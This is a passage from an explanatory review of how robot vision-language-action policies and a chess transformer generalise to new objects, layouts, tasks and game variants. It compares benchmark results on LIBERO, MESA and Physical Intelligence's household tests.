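| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 86.5% | 27.9% | 69.3% |
| π0 | 71.9% | 17.9% | 42.9% | 2.4% |

The full π0.5 beat retrieval on its own features by 16 points on LIBERO and 20 on LIBERO-Plus. Those features were worse for retrieval than those of a small, ordinary image classifier, which gave 88.7% on LIBERO and 75.5% on LIBERO-Plus with the same lookup. The action network in π0.5 must therefore do something more useful than this lookup. The same is true of π0, whose features were almost useless for retrieval after training on LIBERO.

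This is good evidence against the simplest version of the lookup explanation, but it does not rule out a more sophisticated one. The test used one layer of each network, compressed the features heavily and compared only images, while a VLA's action network may combine much more information. However, for SmolVLA and π0-FAST, lookup on the same features did far better than the full model under the LIBERO-Plus changes. Their image-and-text networks contained useful information that their action networks did not use.

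Which policy did better on LIBERO-Plus also depended on the type of change. π0.5 beat the best untrained retrieval policy when the arm started in a new pose (78% against 58%) and when the objects had a new layout (83% against 67%). Retrieval did better with reworded instructions, a noisy image, a new background or a new camera angle. Each type had only 60 variants, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with π0.5 being better at adjusting its movements. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the recorded solution largely intact, which favours retrieval.

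### Changes that require a different action

Counterfactual changes test for replay better than nuisance changes do, because repeating the familiar behaviour fails when they occur. Chen and colleagues define both kinds of change using $a^*(o, \ell)$, the action that the task requires given observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$, ignoring small differences in how the robot carries it out. A change from $(o, \ell)$ to $(o', \ell')$ is a nuisance change if $a^*(o', \ell') = a^*(o, \ell)$ and a counterfactual change if the two differ. Swapping the mug with the bowl is a counterfactual change, because the robot now has to reach somewhere else for the mug.

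They tested π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO-PRO with the instruction error corrected. These are the averages over the four suites:

| Change | Type | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96% | 92% |
| New object appearance | Nuisance | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap positions | Counterfactual | 27% | 1% |
| Different task | Counterfactual | 26% | 20% |

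An average over all four changes would have given π0.5 a score of 59%, hiding the difference between the two types.

Nuisance changes can lower success. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) used a larger set of rewordings and trained their policies only on the Goal suite. Rewording cut the success of π0.5 from 93.0% to 73.6% and that of SmolVLA from 72.0% to 4.5%. In 94% of cases, however, π0.5's actions after a rewording resembled its actions for the correct task more than those for any of the other nine tasks. Rewording usually made π0.5 carry out the right task less accurately rather than choose a different one.

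Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with counterfactual changes to the verb, the object, the destination or the objects' positions, and an annotator labelled what the robot did. In 69% of the trials the robot failed by following a familiar behaviour, usually the original task (52% of trials) but sometimes another task from the demonstrations (15%) or a mixture. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27% and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

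Chen and colleagues designed these trials to expose replay, so the 69% share of familiar behaviour does not estimate how often π0.5 fails in general. For two types of change, the familiar behaviour could still be correct, and excluding those trials raises the share to 87%.

When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials. A policy that did not use the instruction would not be expected to switch, so the new wording did affect which task the robot carried out.

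The robot used vision to guide its hand but not to check that it had the right object. In nine trials, the experimenters swapped the requested object with another, then moved the other object 10 cm from the requested object's usual place. Each time, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding, meaning that the policy has tied an instruction to a familiar behaviour, which it then adjusts to the scene.

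The experimenters also changed the policy's internal state. In π0.5, the action network reads a set of stored numbers that the image-and-text network computes from the current images and instruction. During an Object task, they kept replacing these numbers with ones computed from the instruction and first image of another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials. This never happened in 200 control trials, where the numbers came from the original task.

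The intervention shows that these numbers help determine where the arm goes. The numbers also contained information from the other task's image, so the effect can't be attributed to the instruction alone. They stayed fixed while the scene changed, which may be why the robot never completed the other task. In a separate test, the researchers kept the image and replaced only the part that depended on the instruction. For a single prediction, this shifted the robot's planned movement towards the expert's movement for the new instruction. Language therefore has its own influence on the choice of behaviour, at least over short stretches.

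### Why the demonstrations fit both policies

Suppose the mug is on the left in every demonstration of "pick up the mug". One policy might learn to find the mug and reach for it, while another learns to reach left whenever it receives that instruction. Chen and colleagues call the first a grounded policy and the second an instruction-keyed one:

$$\pi_{\text{grounded}}(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(o, r(\ell))\big)$$

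$$\pi_{\text{keyed}}(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big)$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is what the instruction refers to, $g$ finds it in the scene, and $k(\ell)$ is the recorded instruction most similar to $\ell$. The instruction-keyed policy is an idealisation, since π0.5 also uses vision to adjust its movements.

Both policies reach left in every demonstration, so they fit the data equally well. The same holds for flow matching, the method used to train π0.5 and GR00T. Training mixes the expert's action sequence $a$ with random noise $z$ to give

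$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)z + \lambda a$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the expert's actions). The network learns to predict the direction $a - z$, which leads from the noise to the expert's actions. With a squared-error loss, its best possible prediction is the average direction given everything it receives:

$$v^*(x_\lambda, \lambda, o, \ell) = \mathbb{E}[a - z \mid x_\lambda, \lambda, o, \ell]$$

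If the instruction almost completely determines the expert's actions in the training data, knowing the scene adds very little, and

$$\mathbb{E}[a - z \mid x_\lambda, \lambda, o, \ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a - z \mid x_\lambda, \lambda, k(\ell)]$$

A network can then reach nearly the lowest possible loss by using the instruction as a lookup key. As in causal confusion, a cue predicts the expert's action in the recordings but not after the situation changes. The equations show that the training loss does not penalise this shortcut, but they do not prove that a network will learn it.

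More demonstrations with the mug on the left would not help. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of LIBERO demonstrations from 25% to 100% of the original set, success after counterfactual changes stayed at least 34 points below ordinary success in every suite.

Demonstrations with the mug on the right do help, because a policy that looks for the mug can then score higher than one that uses only the instruction. If half the demonstrations show each side, the instruction-only policy can do no better than give each direction a probability of 0.5, which scores −0.69 on the log-probability objective for that choice. The policy that looks for the mug can score close to 0.

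### Pairing scenes that need different actions

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Equivariant Counterfactual Training. It adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action because the scene is different. It also puts each demonstration and its counterpart into the same training update and adds their ordinary imitation losses:

$$L(o, \ell, a) + L(o', \ell, a')$$

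For LIBERO, they made the counterparts by mirroring or shifting the objects, transforming the recorded path to match, and replaying it in the simulator. They kept only the replays that completed the task.

The camera images also have to show which action is right. In an early version for the Object suite, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, so the robot had to reach somewhere else, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects after mirroring them, avoided this drop.

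With the full method, π0.5 succeeded in 59% of trials with swapped objects, compared with 36% after ordinary training with otherwise matched settings. Success on different tasks rose from 21% to 28%. Most of the improvement with swapped objects came from the new demonstrations, although pairing them added 2 to 5 points in three of the four suites. Pairing can also help without new data. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, already has demonstrations of the same instruction in scenes with different layouts. When these were paired, π0.5 completed five tasks in a row in 76% of test sequences, up from 58%, but this comparison used only one training run per method.

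The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm that put named objects, such as a coffee can or a purple cube, into a box. Every model learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard model's demonstrations all showed the same layout, while those for the other two models covered four layouts, made by mirroring the original arrangement on the table.

| Training | Original layout | Unseen positions | Two cans swapped |
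|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 14 |
| Four layouts, with pairing | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

For the swap test, Chen and colleagues retrained the four-layout models without the one layout that matched the swapped arrangement.

The improvement from 3 to 35 successes at unseen positions is too large to be chance, and it required no extra demonstrations. Most of it came from varying the layout. The further gain from pairing, from 30 to 35, could easily be chance with only 40 trials. The test was also only modestly novel, since the objects and the task were familiar and only the positions were new. A retrieval policy would probably benefit from four layouts too, because its memory would contain reaches in more directions. The experiment shows how to collect more useful demonstrations, but the trained network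 may still rely on familiar movements.

The simulated results suggest that the benefit is mostly limited to what the new demonstrations vary. When Chen and colleagues asked for the bowl to go to a new destination in the Spatial suite, the official π0.5 put it in the old place in 29 of 30 trials, while the model with the new training did so in 3. When they asked for a different object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data named the same black bowl, and mirroring the scenes had not changed that.

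## How do current robot policies handle new objects, places and tasks?

Current robot policies work fairly well when a familiar object starts in a new position or has to go to a new destination. They do much worse with kinds of object that weren't in their robot demonstrations, and they often fail when a task has one more step than the demonstrated ones. The newest policies can perform some tasks that nobody deliberately demonstrated, although it is hard to tell how new those tasks are.

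### Four kinds of change on one table

In LIBERO, a policy can often infer the task from the scene, so it can succeed without relying much on the instruction. MESA makes this harder by putting several objects and destinations in each simulated tabletop scene, so more than one training task is possible. With an apple, a tomato, a tray and a pan on the table, the robot can't tell what to do without the instruction. When Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 randomly chosen instructions instead of the right ones, its success rate fell sharply.

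The single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of 70 tasks, such as putting a lime in a bowl or opening a drawer and putting a carrot in it. A program generated them from 1,125 demonstrations recorded by people. It cut the recordings into steps, such as grasping an apple or placing something on a plate, adjusted each step to a new arrangement of objects, and joined the steps together. The researchers trained six policies on the result and gave each one 50 trials per task. π0.5 had the highest score in all five suites:

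| Suite | What is new | Tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Only the arrangement and the mix of surrounding objects | 70 | 62.8% |
| Position | The object starts in the half of the table where it never started in training | 10 | 68.6% |
| Instance | A different example of a familiar kind of object | 20 | 55.4% |
| Combination | A new pairing or sequence of familiar steps | 20 | 46.7% |
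| Category | A kind of object absent from the demonstrations, sometimes with a new destination too | 20 | 26.4% |

The differences between these scores do not measure the effect of each change, because the suites contain different tasks. π0.5 scored higher with new positions than in distribution only because the ten tasks in the position suite were easier than average. For positions and instances, a fairer comparison is possible, since the in-distribution suite includes the same tasks without the change. Averaging the results that Wilcox and colleagues give for each of those tasks produces these figures:

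| Policy | Familiar positions | New positions | Familiar instances | New instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.0% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| π0 | 64.6% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 46.0% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 22.7% |

π0.5's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points when objects started in new positions, which could be chance with 500 trials in each condition. The same change halved GR00T's success rate. The position test is fairly mild, because objects in the other tasks seem to have started in both halves of the table. The robot had probably practised reaching everywhere on the table, and only the combination of object and half was new.

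The average drop of 9 points for new instances across 20 tasks is too large to be chance, but it is a poor guide to what will happen with any particular new object. π0.5's success at putting cheese on a plate fell from 84% to 28% with a different piece of cheese, while its success at putting fish in a pan rose from 72% to 80% with a different fish.

MESA also has a two-armed version, in which a change of position can mean that the other arm has to act. π0.5 usually managed this on pick-and-place tasks but did badly with sliding cabinets. Its average success on three cabinet tasks fell from 40% to 10% when the cabinet and the object were on opposite sides, because they had always been on the same side in training. Opening a cabinet requires precise contact with a moving part, and the policies had apparently learned that movement for one arrangement in a way that didn't transfer.

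### New pairings and longer sequences

The 46.7% for new combinations averages very different results across 20 tasks. Twelve of them have the same structure as the training tasks but pair an object with a new destination, such as an apple with a plate. π0.5 averaged 65% on these, about the same as its in-distribution score. As in the orange-duck experiment, a policy that had seen both parts separately could usually combine them.

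One of the twelve tests deliberately departed from the demonstrations. The instruction was to put a cup in the left side of the dish drainer, but every demonstration had used the right side. π0.5 succeeded in 34% of trials for the left side, compared with 62% for the right.

The other eight tasks have a longer sequence of steps than any training task. Four require the robot to put two objects in the same place, although every demonstration of putting things down involved only one object. π0.5 succeeded in an average of 4.5% of trials, which is lower than the extra chances to fail in a longer task would explain. In the training tasks that used a basket, it succeeded 77% of the time. If it could repeat that step just as reliably, it would put two objects in a basket in about 59% of trials (0.77²), but it put the lemon and the lime in the basket in only 12%.

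π0.5 did better, at 33%, on the four tasks that involved opening a container, putting something in it and closing it. The demonstrations included opening and then filling, and also filling and then closing, but never all three. These two kinds of demonstration overlap at the filling step, so a policy that has just put an apple in a box is in a situation from which some demonstrations continue. No demonstration continues from a filled basket to a second object. This may explain the difference between 33% and 4.5%, although the researchers did not test the explanation, and one of the four containers, a microwave, defeated π0.5 almost completely (2%).

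### Did the robot choose the wrong task or fail to finish the right one?

A failure with a new kind of object can mean that the robot did not know which object to pick up, or that it knew but dropped it. To help separate these cases, Wilcox and colleagues recorded whether a robot that failed its task had completed one of the other tasks possible in the scene. If $S$ is the share of trials in which the robot did what the instruction asked and $D$ is the share in which it completed a different task instead, the language-following rate is

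$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

$L$ is the share of completed tasks that were the requested ones. On the in-distribution suite, π0.5 had $S = 62.8\%$ and $L = 87.6\%$, which implies that $D$ was about 9%. Per 100 trials, it completed the requested task in about 63, a different task in about 9 and neither in about 28.

With new kinds of object, $S$ was 26.4% and $L$ was 44.1%. Per 100 trials, the robot completed the right task in 26, a wrong task in 34 and neither in 40, so it was more likely to finish a wrong task than the one it was given. Most of the fall in success came from choosing the wrong task, since the number of wrong tasks rose by 25 and the number of unfinished ones by only 12.

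A trial in which the robot finishes nothing does not count towards $L$, even if the robot spent the whole time reaching for the wrong object. A clumsy policy can therefore make fewer recorded mistakes than a skilful one, because completing the wrong task also takes skill. π0.5's mistakes on the single-arm tasks were mostly understandable, such as picking up an apple when the instruction named a tomato or a peach.

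These results indicate that after training on MESA, π0.5 often could not match an unfamiliar word to the right object. Its image-and-text model had already been trained on an enormous range of pictures and captions, which presumably included radishes and scones. Training on a few dozen tasks may have damaged this general knowledge or left the action network unable to use it. Results from GR00T N1.6 give this explanation some support. By default, its image-and-text model stays fixed while the rest of the policy is trained, and on the two-armed tasks with new kinds of object it reached a language-following rate of 55.6%, against 28.7% for π0.5. But GR00T also uses a different image-and-text model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping that model fixed.

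### A language model that had no demonstrations

GPT-6.1-Sol, the general language model that controlled MESA's two-armed robot without training on its demonstrations, did not lose accuracy with new kinds of object. Before each movement, it received the instruction, three camera images and the positions of the robot's arms and grippers, but not the positions of the objects. It then output target positions for the grippers, and ordinary control software moved the arms there.

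GPT-6.1-Sol's overall score was higher with new kinds of object than in distribution, partly because the two suites contain different mixtures of tasks. On tasks that only required picking something up and putting it down, it scored 64% in distribution and 57% with new kinds of object, a difference that could easily be chance with ten trials per task. On the same tasks, π0.5 fell from 88% to 14%.

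The two systems failed for nearly opposite reasons. π0.5 was much better than GPT-6.1-Sol at familiar movements but often picked the wrong object when the objects were unfamiliar. GPT-6.1-Sol had a language-following rate of 79.5% with new kinds of object, but it succeeded in only 26.5% of in-distribution tasks that involved passing an object between hands and 13.1% of those with cabinets and boxes. It also typically took 13 times as long to choose its movements as the simulated robot took to make them.

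GPT-6.1-Sol also did better at putting two objects in one place, succeeding in 6 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 150 for π0.5. A policy trained only on one-object demonstrations has no examples of continuing after the first object. A language model has not been trained to stop there, and it can easily count the objects it has placed.

### Tidying homes that the robot had not seen

MESA tests policies trained on a modest, carefully controlled dataset. Physical Intelligence, the American company that develops the π models, has instead tested policies trained on very large and varied datasets. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) introduced the model of that name and reports tests in three real homes that were not in the training data. Wheeled robots with two arms had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took about two to five minutes, and the robots completed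 most of the steps in all three homes.

This was a clear advance on earlier tests of vision-language-action models, which mostly took place in rooms like those in the demonstrations. However, the tasks were familiar. The training data included about 400 hours of similar robots doing household chores in about 100 homes, so only the rooms, furniture and particular objects were new.

To find out how much the number of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version learned from the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer examples from each. The researchers tested the models in mock homes. Performance generally improved as the number of locations rose. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves, so being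 in an unfamiliar home reduced its performance on these chores only slightly, if at all.

Recordings from the test homes are not enough on their own. Even the comparison model, which was trained on such recordings, performed much worse when the researchers left out the training on other robots, web images and other material.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives figures for the effect of leaving out each source of data. The robot had to move a named object to its proper place:

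| Data left out | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Laboratory recordings from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Recordings from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns involve different objects, so the useful comparison is down each column, and the 94% in the top row does not mean that new objects are easier. Leaving out web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but lowered performance by 20 points with new ones, which suggests that the robot recognised some objects only from pictures and text. Leaving out recordings from other robots lowered performance more in both columns. Each deletion also reduced the total amount of data, so the table does not separate the effects of variety and quantity.

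With new kinds of object, π0.5 scored 94% in the company's test but 26% in MESA. The company tested π0.5 after training it on its full mixture of data, using robots of a type well represented in that data. MESA retrained the model on 70 simulated tasks and tested it on new computer-generated objects. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single difference. But the contrast shows that how well π0.5 generalises to new objects depends on the data it last learned from and on how closely the test resembles the rest of its training data.

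Wilcox and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 trained on recordings from a real arm of the same type, without any MESA demonstrations. It completed fewer than 2% of the intermediate steps.

### Instructions that reverse the robot's habits

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that the company released in April 2026. Its training data include recordings from many types of robot, videos of people, and attempts by earlier models, including failed ones. Imitating failures would normally make a policy worse, so the researchers labelled each episode with its speed, quality and any mistakes, and the model learned to act according to the labels. In use, it always receives labels for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

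π0.7 can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image-generating network, pretrained on web images and videos, draws this picture from the current view and the instruction. In several of the hardest tests, the result therefore belongs to the two networks together.

Some of these tests use the same kind of counterfactual change that exposed replay on LIBERO. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the recordings only showed the reverse.

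π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and its intermediate successor, π0.6, on both. It needed the generated pictures to do well at moving food back to the fridge. With a picture of the plate in the fridge, the policy only has to work out how to bring that scene about, so much of the work of overriding the habit falls to the image network. This is still good evidence that the whole system can act against a strong pattern in its demonstrations. But there were only two such tasks, and in both the individual movements, such as opening a fridge or dropping a cup in a container, were familiar.

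### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

The researchers next tested π0.7 on a task and a robot that had each appeared in its training data, but never together. Nearly all its recordings of folding laundry came from a small, light robot with two arms. None came from a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to control precisely. With the help of the generated pictures, π0.7 folded T-shirts using the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts.

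For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced robot operators tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice, including with the small robot, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. On a score that gives credit for partly folded shirts, the operators got 90.9% and the policy got 85.6%.

The human result helps indicate how difficult the task is, but it does not establish that the policy and the human operators were equally good. Each operator made three attempts and could learn from the first before making the second. A success rate of about 80% in 30 attempts also has a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 63 to 91%.

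How π0.7 moved is at least as informative as its success rate. People using the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 approached from directly above, which suits their size and position, so it was not copying the recorded folding movements. It may have learned the vertical grasp from recordings of the UR5e arms doing other things, and Ai and colleagues do not report a search for such examples. Even so, it would still be recombining what it learned by applying one robot's way of grasping to another robot's task.

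### New tasks and the air fryer

π0.7 could also carry out several short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data. These included pressing down the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. They resemble familiar actions, such as pushing, scooping and wiping, but apply them to new objects.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model could not complete longer tasks without help. The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which requires opening the appliance, putting the potato in its basket and closing it. The company's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot completed only part of the task when given just the overall instruction. It did much better when a person coached it through the steps with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

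With coaching, the person decides each step and the robot only carries it out. The success therefore shows that π0.7 can handle an unfamiliar appliance one step at a time, while the uncoached attempt shows that it could not reliably plan the sequence. The researchers later used the coaching sessions to train a version of the model that issues the step-by-step instructions itself. The robot then did the task alone about as well as with live coaching. This is adaptation, not zero-shot performance, but it takes unusually little effort because the new training data are instructions and no one has to demonstrate movements.

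After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot handled the basket of an air fryer. It also found air fryer footage in DROID, a public collection of recordings from a different robot arm. The company considers all of these recordings quite different from what its robot did in the test.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that the task was new. In the DROID clip, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of the sweet-potato task with a different object and robot. The criticism is fair, and it makes the result look less like a new task and more like a familiar one with a new object, robot and room. That is still a considerable change, because the arm in the clip has a different shape and the policy could not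 have copied its movements directly. To find out how much the clip mattered, the company would have to delete it and the two episodes, retrain the model and repeat the test, as DeepMind did with orange ducks, but it has not reported doing so.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, because their dataset is so large, a skill they consider unseen may appear in it under a different label or in the background of another task. They argue that compositional generalisation consists of recombining such pieces, and that users will not care whether a behaviour is entirely new. The definition is reasonable, but a successful test can show how far a policy recombines its experience only if the researchers know which combinations were in its training data, and for π0.7 they mostly do not know this.

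The same uncertainty affects their summary of the results, which reports success rates of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on seen tasks. The two ranges come from different tasks, so, as with MESA's suites, the gap between them does not measure how much novelty lowers success. If some of the "unseen" tasks had close matches in the training data, novelty probably lowers success more than the results suggest.

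### Does more varied data explain the improvement?

The experiment with 104 locations suggests that training in more homes helps a policy work in unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues tested whether training on more varied tasks helps with unfamiliar tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. Removing the diverse fifth hurt performance on the new short tasks much more. Both versions learned from the same amount of data, so quantity cannot explain the difference.

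This is the best evidence that task diversity contributed to π0.7's performance on new tasks, but the most diverse fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain the recordings closest to the test tasks. If it included someone scooping flour, removing it would make the model worse at scooping rice even if diversity in general had no effect. Removing the close matches from both versions' training data would help separate their effect from that of diversity.

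MESA's equivalent experiment had a different result. Wilcox and colleagues roughly doubled the training data by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 extra tasks to the original 7,000 demonstrations. The extra tasks used the same verbs with different objects and did not overlap with the tests.

| Suite | π0 | π0 with extra tasks | π0.5 | π0.5 with extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 43.1% | 43.4% | 62.8% | 59.0% |
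| Position | 42.2% | 54.4% | 68.6% | 69.2% |
| Instance | 34.0% | 33.2% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Combination | 27.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 45.6% |
| Category | 11.6% | 8.7% | 26.4% | 23.0% |

The only clear gain was π0's 12 points with new positions. The paper's main text describes π0.5's changes as statistically insignificant, but the test results in the appendix show two significant declines, one in distribution (p < 0.001) and one with new kinds of object (p = 0.04). The decline with new kinds of object is weak evidence because the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. The decline in distribution is too clear to be explained that way.

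Several differences between the experiments could account for the conflicting results:

| | π0.7 | MESA |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removed the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks | Added 736 tasks to the original 70 |
| Stage | The model's main training on robot data | Retraining after its developers had already pretrained it |
| Variety | Many tasks, robots and rooms | More objects, but the same verbs, robot and table |
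| Source | Mostly real robots | A simulator, from 1,125 human recordings |
| Test | New short tasks on real robots | New positions, instances, combinations and kinds of object |

The amount of training may be the simplest explanation for π0.5's losses. Wilcox and colleagues doubled the data but kept the number of training steps the same, so the model spent only about half as much time on the original 70 tasks, and a small decline on them is to be expected. Longer training might have shown a benefit that this trade-off hid.

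The kind of variety in the training data probably matters too. A policy that has only learned to pick up, place, open and close has no basis for scooping rice, however many vegetables it has practised on. The extra MESA tasks could not have helped with new kinds of action, and MESA does not test them. But this does not fully explain the results, because the extra tasks did add objects, and new kinds of object became no easier. Perhaps a few more kinds of simulated object add little to a model that has already learned from web images. If new objects are hard because retraining damages the model's knowledge of those images, more retraining of the same kind would not solve the problem.

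Pretraining had a much larger effect in MESA than the extra tasks did. With 10 demonstrations per task, π0.5 did better than π0 with 100. The two models have similar designs, but π0.5's pretraining included web data and recordings from many more homes. Pretraining on robot data does not always help, though. Wilcox and colleagues trained a version of π0 from the same image-and-text model but without the robot pretraining. It averaged 22.8% on the single-arm tasks, well below π0's 31.7%. On the two-armed tasks it averaged 30.4%, slightly above π0's 29.6%, even though π0's pretraining had included similar two-armed robots.

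Training on recordings of people may also make a large difference. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports tests by the American company Figure, whose humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. The test covered ten times as many homes as π0.5's and used a stricter standard of success. But like the deletions from π0.5's data, it only compares having a dataset with not having it, so it does not show whether the dataset's variety, size or close resemblance to household chores was responsible.

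No one has varied these factors separately at a large scale. A useful experiment would hold the amount of data and training constant and vary only the number of verbs or only the number of objects, both during pretraining and afterwards. It would also train each version more than once, whereas MESA's results come from a single trained copy of each policy. Repeated training runs are very expensive for models of π0.7's size, which is probably why controlled evidence about them is scarce.

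### Adapting with a few minutes of data

A robot that fails a new task zero-shot may still learn it quickly. The American company Generalist released GEN-1.5 in August 2026 and tested it on ten simple tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% with one demonstration in the model's input, and 83% after brief further training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. These figures are not comparable with π0.7's 60 to 80% because GEN-1.5 received demonstrations of every task.

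Commercial users still depend on this kind of adaptation. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that gives other companies access to its latest models. Customers upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune a model on them before deploying it.

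## Can agents trained on recorded play handle unfamiliar positions and games?

Physical Intelligence could not be sure how new π0.7's tasks were, because the model's training data were too large and varied to search completely. Chess avoids this problem because a short program can delete every position of a certain kind from the training data. Researchers can then check whether the agent's moves are legal and use a chess engine to measure how good they are. Video games are closer to what robots face, with unfamiliar scenery, controls and goals, but it is harder to establish how much of a game is new to the agent.

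### Deleting positions from chess

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with about 270 million parameters to choose a move from a text description of the board. The positions came from 10 million games on the website Lichess, but the correct answer for each was the move that Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, rated highest. The model is therefore a behavioural clone of an engine. Unlike the engine, it does not search through continuations, and nothing stops it from choosing an illegal move.

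A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. A player can therefore end up with more pieces of one kind than they started with, such as three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers deleted all such positions, about 2.5 million, which left 525 million.

They then tested the model on positions of the deleted kinds and on two other unfamiliar kinds. One was the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The other was a set of artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

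| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the deleted kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

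Mészáros and colleagues distinguish rule extrapolation (choosing legal moves in unfamiliar positions) from strategy adaptation (choosing good ones). The first should be easier because most rules about movement are local. A bishop moves diagonally until something blocks it, however many bishops are on the board, but whether moving it is a good idea depends on the rest of the position.

The puzzles are the best evidence that the model learned general rules. It chose an illegal move in only 4 of the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece (one that cannot move without exposing its own king to capture). Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, although the best move in many of these probably involved a different piece.

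The high legal rate in Chess960 starting positions is weaker evidence. The pawns stand where they do in standard chess, so moving any of them one or two squares forward is always legal. By the paper's count, the model did this in 851 of 959 positions. In the other 108, it made 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves. It chose one of the same two pawn moves in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish chose one of those two in 28%. This looks more like repetition of familiar openings than adaptation to the new arrangement.

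On the artificial boards, the model usually made legal moves but seems to have had no useful strategy. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best in 13.8% of cases. If a typical board has about 70 legal moves (a rough estimate), choosing one at random would do about as well.

Strategy held up much better in the puzzles. The model fully solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, this difference could be due to chance, though the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions and may have been easier.

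In game positions with extra pieces, by contrast, agreement with Stockfish was only a little over half its usual level. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counts only Stockfish's top move. A puzzle has one clearly best move at each turn, whereas a player with two extra queens can often win in many ways. But even when any of Stockfish's ten best moves counted, agreement was 43%, compared with 94% in familiar positions, so the model probably did play worse. The researchers do not report a comparison model trained on the full data, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from deleting such positions.

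### Playing whole games of Chess960 and Horde

A whole game is a closed-loop test because the model has to play from the positions its own moves create. Mészáros and colleagues entered their model in tournaments against Stockfish, with 100 games at each of its five lowest skill levels. They also let it play on Lichess against both people and programs.

Besides standard chess and Chess960, the tests included Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the normal pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. The opponents in the Horde tournament were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants.

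| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Tournament score | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

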